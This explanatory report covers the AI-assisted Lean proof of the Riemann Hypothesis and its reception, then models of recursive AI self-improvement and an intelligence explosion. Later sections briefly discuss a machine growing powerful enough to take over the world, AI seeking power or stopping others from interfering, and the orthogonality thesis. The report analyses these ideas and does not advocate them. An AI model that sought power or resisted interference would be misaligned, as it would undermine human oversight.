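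According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). A model doesn't need courage to try a route that might fail, because it has no career to risk. Foresight is harder to explain by the amount of work a model can do, because it means recognising which combination is worth pursuing.

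OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium problem, had a much worse reception. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the 1,147 pages "slop". He denied that they solved half of the prize problem and saw few of the new ideas it needs. Woit also objected that the published assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims in the text. Even an exact match would not show that the theorem is the one physicists wanted.

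### A failed attempt in August

Before Alpöge's proof, Claude had tried to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude failed but found a different result along the way, about the proportion of zeros that lie on Riemann's line. The method could not be extended to prove that all of them do.

In the first of two sessions, Claude proposed 650 ideas, all of which failed. In the second, it coordinated about 60 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task), downloaded 54 papers and wrote hundreds of small programs. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output in total. Copying it would take an expert typist more than a year and a half of full-time work. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, it would cost about $1,550 to generate.

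The product was a paper of about 35 pages and a Lean proof of its result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, examined how the work related to earlier research. So a large amount of inexpensive work did produce something new, though nobody had asked for that result.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page statement, which is almost the only evidence of who did what. He works for Anthropic, Claude's developer, and published the statement the day after the company went public, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Anthropic therefore had an interest in Claude getting the credit. Alpöge says that a cynical reading of the timing is false. Outsiders could check the proof without trusting him, but they cannot check his account of the collaboration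 in the same way.

He started from a simpler setting, in which mathematicians count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved versions of the Riemann Hypothesis there, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an easier argument for some of the same cases. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each zero counting many times. The number of times a zero counts is called its multiplicity, so (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3.

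Suppose the polynomial has degree 10,300 and each solution is a zero of multiplicity 100. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counted with multiplicity, so there are at most

10,300 / 100 = 103 solutions

Mathematicians use derivatives to find multiplicity in a polynomial. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way, so the method had no obvious counterpart for primes.

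Alpöge writes that he guided the work towards combining "two quite different ideas" from the simpler setting. One appears to be a version of Stepanov's argument without multiplicity, which he recognised in OpenAI's October release. The other appears to be a new and very simple proof of the results of Weil and Deligne. It splits a sum using Fourier analysis, which breaks a quantity into waves, and then needs little more than the sign of one part.

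To use these ideas on primes, he and Claude needed a substitute for multiplicity. They built it from theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain does part of what multiplicity does in Stepanov's method. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*, which means 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. He says this was one of tens of times Claude left him in awe, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

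*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished argument into three stages.

1. The chains of lifts give an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The limit holds throughout stretches of numbers that start as late as one likes, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would force some of those sums over the limit, so no such zero exists.
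3. The zeta function is symmetrical about the line where the real part is 1/2, so a zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right. All the zeros in question must therefore lie on the line.

The second and third stages are well understood. The first is the difficult one. It also draws on several other parts of modern number theory, and Alpöge is least sure of himself there. He admits he has little mastery of the functions the later lifts produce, and warns that his summary of the parts where Claude is the expert "might make zero sense".

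Alpöge's timeline of the whole effort covers only 41 days, from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Seventeen million lines of code

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no conventional paper. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

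Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted it. Different people wrote these checkers in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he checked the code himself at the University of Waterloo and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

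Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, describes a loud critic who claimed that the code did not prove the hypothesis. The comparison with Mathlib's statement is a direct answer to that claim, and experts have found no serious error.

The code was also far longer than necessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. It proves the same five theorems and passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. A second version, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines. Alpöge had said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later explained this was a joke and acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

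The original length is therefore poor evidence that the proof was mostly labour, although it shows how freely a model can produce material. Claude could write valid steps that the proof did not need and tidy it later. A person writing by hand would have had to find a shorter proof first.

### The rival manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft in which Alessandro Masullo aimed to prove a broader form of the hypothesis without AI. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years. His former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had spent months reading the draft and found it credible. If the draft were correct, it would show that one person could find the ideas needed to prove the hypothesis.

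It is far from established, however. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Vakil updated his post about eight hours later because several people, with the help of AI models, had noticed problems. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy could work. On page 522 of the 940-page manuscript, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems. He said that the paper was not fit for submission.

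Experts have to read Masullo's manuscript because it can't be run through a checker, and they can miss serious problems even after months of reading. Alpöge's code was much longer but took about a day to confirm.

### Proof without understanding

Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Conrad as calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. There is good reason to object, because most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis and hoped a proof would explain why it is true. Hundreds of results already assume the hypothesis, however, and the Lean code does establish those that rest on the versions it proves.

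Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics (International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). But withholding the code would also have delayed the explanation, since everyone now trying to explain the proof is working from the code.

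Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that relied heavily on AI and still lack a full independent review by people. It also reports that a group called Axiom Math has extended the method to other zeta functions, though the extension depends on three outside assumptions that still need checking. If the extension holds, the method will be useful beyond the problem it was developed for, which is one sign of a real idea.

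The guide does show one central idea of the proof, which is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very high power of a number but cannot be large. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by 2^100 but smaller than 2^100 must be zero. High divisibility therefore plays roughly the same role for whole numbers as multiplicity did for Stepanov's polynomials.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks that producing proofs may no longer be the bottleneck in mathematics. According to Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học*, Tao similarly argued in a lecture at Harvard that solving problems should no longer be the main goal of research, and that people should concentrate on asking questions, explaining results and directing the machines.

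### The forecasts

Almost nobody had expected the proof so soon. In July, the predicted date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was still 2035. In October, Tao had suggested that people and AI together might find a proof by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05%.

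The error may be partly due to the many people on Metaculus who do not keep their forecasts up to date. But Tao was well informed and had seen the October results. He and others probably thought the problem needed ideas that models could not yet supply or help to find. They may have been wrong about the models, or about how much of the problem could be solved with known ideas and a great deal of work.

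The forecasts that followed may have been too optimistic instead. P versus NP is another Millennium problem, and within a week its chance of being solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a betting market. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction.

### Connection or throughput

Steven Strogatz of Cornell described the collaboration as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". On this reading, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did the work. Alpöge says he brought the two ideas together and found the right analogy for primes, which supports the claim that he chose the direction. The contrast with August also supports it, because Claude tried hundreds of ideas then and proved something else. However, Alpöge's guidance was not the only difference between the two attempts, since OpenAI's October results did not exist in August and Claude may have improved in the meantime.

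The second half is harder to accept. Alpöge does not yet understand much of the proof, whereas a jockey understands the race. Claude also could not choose a chain of √*X* lifts just by working through cases. Even if it tried many lengths first, it had to judge which might work, because nobody could run Lean on a proof that did not yet exist. Keating had found familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but had the first impression that the full proof was "completely different" in this respect.

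The work seems to meet Tao's standard of a new connection, at least partly. Root.cz calls the link between primes, elliptic curves and theta functions surprising. Riemann used a theta function in 1859 to prove the symmetry of his zeta function, so the link is not wholly new, but using long chains of theta lifts in place of multiplicity appears to be new. Alpöge says he and Claude made that connection together, so it is not a clear case of a model finding one alone. The unit distance result is a better example, although it is a smaller advance.

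All of this depended on an evaluator that accepts only valid proofs. With it, Claude could produce millions of lines that nobody had read, and Sernau's team could safely delete most of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI itself. Understanding AI considers it equally possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

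Hairer's standard is the hardest to apply, because a new idea is hard to recognise before someone has explained it. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate about primes. Holtz does not derive the arithmetic bound that the estimate needs. Alpöge and Claude built their chains of theta lifts for that part of the proof.

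## How fast capability could grow on each account

Forecasters missed the date of the Riemann proof by years. The pace of AI may be even harder to predict, because AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors. This feedback loop could keep accelerating progress, or it could be limited by something it does not speed up. The likely limit depends partly on what intelligence consists of.

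### Good's argument and Bostrom's ratio

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

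The definition implies that the machine could improve on human designs, but not that the improvements would add up to an explosion. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before (5 points, then 2.5, and so on), every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Progress would also slow if each design took twice as long as the last.

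Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a later guide from the same reading group:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. The equation is true by definition, so a forecast depends on how these two quantities change. Suppose an AI does all of its own research, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*.

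| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | *I*² | Intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time |
| Stays the same | *I* | Intelligence doubles again and again at fixed intervals |
| Rises in proportion | 1 | Intelligence grows by the same amount every year |

Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort put into improving a system, to rise steeply once AI reaches human level. At first, more investors and researchers would quickly join the effort, and later the AI would do more of the work itself. He uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own actions become the main cause of its improvement. Since he also expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, to fall, he thinks AI would probably go from human level to superintelligence in anything from minutes to years.

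A successful company can be very far from crossover. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their work time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The guide also compares funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of technical progress, and finds surprisingly little relationship. This is only one industry, but it suggests a rush of investment need not speed up progress much.

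*Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence) argues that growth could well be smooth. In that case, an AI equal to all the world's AI researchers combined would progress at the same rate they do and need decades to double its intelligence. This is the middle row of the table, with a very long doubling time.

### Speed: doublings that take less and less time

The simplest explosion needs only faster computers. Suppose researchers double computer speed in two years, and the researchers are AI systems that run on the machines they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

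2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Ten doublings would take 3.996 years and make the computers 1,024 times as fast. At four years the speed would be infinite, which is physically impossible, so the loop must break down before then. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985. *Can Intelligence Explode* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. The distinction matters here because the researchers in this loop get faster but not better.

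The loop assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. But according to *The Curve of Capability*, each generation of computers takes twice as much computing power to design as the one before. If the design requires only computing, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. The result is ordinary exponential growth, which the chip industry sustained for decades.

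The loop also assumes that faster computers speed up all of the work. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, explained in 1967 why this matters. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

| Speed-up of 90% of the work | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
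| Unlimited | 10 times |

Suppose that 10% of the original two years, or about ten weeks, is spent waiting for a factory to make test chips. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, but never less than ten weeks. Computer speed would double only three times in the first four years. Amdahl's law prevents infinite speed in this example, but speed would eventually double about every ten weeks, which is roughly a 32-fold increase every year.

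The writer Kevin Kelly makes a stronger version of this objection, reported in the reading-group guide. He thinks faster thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. How true this is depends on how much of the slow work more thinking can replace. For example, a researcher who plans more carefully might need fewer experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this possibility in a model of AI research. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, total research output can rise by at most a factor of

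(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is then 10, as in Amdahl's law. With a σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the limit is about 370. The familiar tenfold limit therefore applies only if the remaining tasks are completely irreplaceable.

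### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) estimates the effect of automated researchers by comparing three imaginary companies. Each has a total of 10 million H100-years of computing power, where an H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
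| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading AI companies | The world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in about a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect it to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of 20-fold.

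That guess already allows for steep diminishing returns, since AutomatedCorp has 10 million researcher-years available, 2,500 times as many as NormalCorp. The comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that slower researchers would be a disaster but faster ones would hardly help.

A defender of that view can reply that companies have already balanced their staff against their computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the analogy of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more. They doubt this balance explains much, because computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of researchers.

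A better objection, from a comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, is that research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and this number has not grown in the same way. Developers experimenting on a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, might never have discovered how to train reasoning models, because it was too weak to learn such skills. Greenblatt answers that automated researchers could build smaller models and run many more experiments at that size. This would help only if their improvements made up for the smaller size.

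### Whether researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. They collected figures on staff, pay and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period. The more companies increased their computing power per researcher in response, the more easily one can replace the other.

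The result is an elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. An elasticity of 2 would mean that companies use 2% more computing power per researcher when the cost of researchers rises 1% relative to that of computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful AI researchers could make up for limited computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computing power would increasingly hold research back.

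Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

If the elasticity is 2.58, better software could set off an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If the elasticity is near zero, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

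The second way of counting seems closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which is one of the two inputs they want to compare.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development (R&D) computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of experiments to final training of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. The definitions may differ, but a discrepancy this large leaves the question open.

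If experiments are the bottleneck, how fast capability grows on the speed account depends heavily on how many chips companies can buy and power. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data: what happens when the text runs out

If intelligence comes mainly from data, then faster chips and researchers help only while there is new data to learn from. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, equal to about an eighth of that stock.

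Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues' advice and increase parameters and data at the same rate, the text they need roughly doubles every year. An eightfold increase in available text would then last about three years.

The remaining text might not add much. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, going from 36 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers a model's loss by about 0.03, the same improvement Chinchilla would have gained from doubling its text. This estimate extends the formula well beyond the data used to fit it, but it suggests that text alone will bring slower gains from now on.

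Bostrom suggested that data could cause a sudden jump in capability if a human-level AI quickly read the whole internet. But a commenter on the reading-group guide asked why such an AI would not have read the internet while it was becoming intelligent. The objection has held for language models, whose developers trained them on much of the internet long before the models could do research.

A data explosion would therefore need models to produce useful new data themselves. Gwern suggests that companies could spend billions of dollars on models that daydream and then train smaller, cheaper models on the best results. Competitors often copy a model by training their own on its answers, but they could not easily copy discoveries they did not know to ask about.

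New text is useful only if it contains something the model has not already learned, and an evaluator has to confirm that it is right. A proof checker can verify millions of new proofs, so data for mathematics could keep growing. Medicine has no comparable tool, and testing an idea there usually takes a trial on patients. On the data account, capability should therefore grow rapidly in subjects with easy, reliable tests and more slowly elsewhere.

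Cunningham and colleagues discuss a similar split between "narrow" capabilities, such as improving an algorithm to score well on a benchmark, and "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. They think a feedback loop is more likely to accelerate only the narrow capabilities in the near term.

Researchers disagree about how close a data shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web text. They also cite Anson Ho and colleagues, who think that most new algorithms get more out of the same data, so a shortage would not necessarily stop progress. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are more promising because AI systems can help design them, but developers publish almost nothing about how much data they buy or make.

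### Connections: many small pieces or one missing method

The best-known dispute about an intelligence explosion is between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson recalls agreeing with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence was coming and would matter a great deal. But Yudkowsky favoured scenarios in which a single, apparently harmless machine in a basement unexpectedly grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

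Hanson thinks such a jump is unlikely because he believes intelligence consists of many small pieces. If he is right, better AI comes from thousands of modest inventions made in many places. A team that finds one gains a small lead, but others copy the invention, so no team gets far ahead.

Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights could matter far more, especially if a machine could use them to find others. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) focuses on the returns from "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more a mind can improve by using its latest improvement to work on itself. This depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard further improvements are to make, and the dispute is largely about whether it would stay low.

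Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a sudden jump in capability in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He believes the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that language models lack, and that once somebody finds it, getting from an unimpressive program to a superintelligent one would take little further research.

Children learn language from relatively few words, which is some evidence that a more efficient way of learning remains to be discovered. But that method might not be simple, and discovering it might not soon lead to superintelligence.

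Bostrom also considers that progress could wait for one last key insight after everything else is ready. A comment on the reading-group guide objects that this rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could say the same about any project. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, supports the objection. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and developers then spent years on larger training runs, better data and reinforcement learning before models could do serious research. Byrnes can reply that his method would need much less of this work, but nobody can check that before the method is found.

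### How quickly new combinations improve

The economist Martin Weitzman modelled growth through connection-making more exactly in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He assumed that people create new ideas by pairing old ones, and that each successful new idea can then be paired with others.

Suppose there are 100 ideas and 2% of all pairs produce something useful. Testing all 4,950 pairs yields 99 new ideas, for a total of 199. Testing the new pairs this creates brings the total to 494, and a third round brings it to 2,535. The number of ideas roughly doubles in the first round and grows about fivefold in the third, but the fourth round has about 3 million new pairs to test. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn promising ideas into useful ones, which this report calls the evaluator, and not by the supply of ideas.

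Charles Jones, whose 2021 model Gwern cites, asked how good the best combination is likely to be. With *n* ingredients, each of which can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^*n* possible recipes. Jones treated the quality of each recipe as a random draw. If quality has an exponential tail, the chance that a recipe is better than *x* is e^(−*x*). Among *N* recipes, about *N* × e^(−*x*) are better than *x*, and the best recipe lies roughly where that number falls to 1:

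*N* × e^(−*x*) = 1, so *x* = ln *N*

Replacing *N* with 2^*n* gives

*x* = *n* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × *n*

As the number of ingredients grows, the number of recipes grows much faster, but the quality of the best recipe rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients. The best recipe improves faster if outstanding recipes are less rare. In the last column below, the chance that a recipe's quality exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², so the best of *N* recipes has a quality of about √*N*.

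| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, exponential tail | Best recipe, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 | 1,024 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 27.7 | about 1 million |

The exponential tail fits Hanson's expectation of gradual progress, while the heavier tail fits Yudkowsky's expectation of jumps. Nobody has measured which tail better describes ideas in AI research, so the connection account is compatible with either pace.

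Both columns also assume that somebody tests every recipe. A computer a million times faster could test every recipe with 20 more ingredients, which adds only 13.9 to the best quality under an exponential tail. A better sense of which recipes to try would make most of those tests unnecessary.

### The capability trends to late 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose fairly steadily from September 2024 to September 2026, by about 14 points a year. Epoch also found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, so one new method may have nearly doubled the pace. That is still much smaller than the jump Yudkowsky described.

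Growth in computing power and better algorithms can account for the recent rise. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in training computing power goes with about 15 more points, so a four- to fivefold increase each year would add roughly 10. They also use an estimate that the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, which would add another 7. The total of 17 points a year is slightly more than the observed rise.

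The index fits the speed account if speed includes throughput, because computing power supplies more than half of the predicted gain. It fits Hanson's view equally well. It cannot show how much of the gain comes from data and how much from new connections, because "better algorithms" covers both. It shows no slowdown from a lack of text so far, but developers may not have run out of text yet. It also does not count against Byrnes's view, because a method nobody has found cannot affect the index.

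Steady growth on the index also does not rule out acceleration, because the index has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli reports that this length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days from 2023. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so the trend for the newest models is uncertain.

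### How much research AI does

Developers' own figures have risen much faster. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of them:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by Claude, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
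- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The figures for code and computing measure what goes into research, not how much progress results. In Anthropic's own survey, researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Both surveys rely on self-assessment.

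Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. By Amdahl's law, finishing that 26% instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast if nothing else changed. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the true effect could be larger. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, which is another reason for caution.

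These figures are good evidence that a feedback loop exists. The figures on code and computing fit the speed account. The comparison of research decisions gives the connection account some support, because good judgement about what to try is a large part of finding connections. None of the figures shows whether Claude invents new methods or mostly carries out many familiar steps.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

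A feedback loop can speed up progress without causing an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model this requires

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on their scale, which is equivalent to 15 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The second factor must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the Epoch index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

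To estimate the actual effect, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed no productivity gain at the start and accepted Anthropic's fourfold estimate at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product is

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

Under this model, an outside improvement of 1 unit leads to another 0.56, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. The loop would more than double the effect of outside improvements but would die out without them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker. But they think the effect of each point is growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

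Tadepalli's model is more favourable to an explosion. It separates efficiency (research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). Simpler models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Finney raised a similar objection to the universality argument.

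In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does some tasks extremely quickly, but overall progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Neither kind of progress can therefore produce an explosion alone in the long run.

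Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress accelerating. The margin for capability is much larger. When Tadepalli varied the uncertain figures in 200,000 simulations, 49% of them produced an explosion, but that share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training. Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers about those limits.

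The two models differ less than their results suggest, since both estimate the return to research at about 1. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that return by AI's current contribution to research, while Tadepalli asks what would happen as AI took over nearly all research.

Anthropic's measure is a rough check on Tadepalli's assumption about capability. Under the model's main figures, each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. At one doubling every 131 days, that work should shrink by about 72% in six months. By Anthropic's measure, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% to 74% between February and August, a reduction of only 25%. The two measures are not equivalent, because an AI may be able to do many tasks that its developer does not yet let it lead. But if Anthropic's figure is closer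 to the truth, capability has a much smaller margin than Tadepalli estimates.

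## Whether intelligence brings a drive to act

AI companies are letting their systems lead more research, so those systems choose more of their own next steps. It therefore matters whether intelligence comes with a drive to act. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to pursue its own ends without being asked. Others think intelligence is only a means, so a machine without instructions would stay idle no matter how intelligent it was. They disagree partly because people use "drive" to mean several things.

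### Desires, goals, initiative and power

- **Having desires** means that some outcomes matter to a system, as food matters to a hungry person. Desires may involve feelings, which nobody knows how to detect in a machine.
- **Being goal-directed** means using the abilities one has to bring about a particular outcome. An observer can measure this without knowing whether the system feels anything.
- **Acting unprompted** means pursuing outcomes without a request for each step. This is the drive to act.
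- **Seeking power** means trying to gain resources or influence that would help with many different goals, or to stop others from interfering.

A chess engine is strongly goal-directed but does not act unprompted. If an opponent blocks Stockfish's route to checkmate, it searches for another. But it starts calculating only when another program sends it a position and a command to search, and it stops once it has returned a move.

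The engine even seeks a limited kind of power by capturing pieces and controlling the centre of the board, which helps with almost any plan. It never tries to get more processors because its only options are legal chess moves.

A garden sprinkler on a timer is the opposite case. It starts every morning without a request, but it is hardly goal-directed, since it also waters the garden in a rainstorm. Evidence that a system has one of these properties is therefore weak evidence that it has the others.

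### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. A thirsty man can use reason to work out where the well is, but he walks there because he wants water, and someone with the same knowledge who wasn't thirsty would stay at home.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to machines. In a 2012 paper, he argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence could have making paperclips as its final goal. Learning more about the world would change how it made them, but not the goal itself. The thesis has minor exceptions, since a very simple mind could not represent a complicated goal, and a mind whose goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

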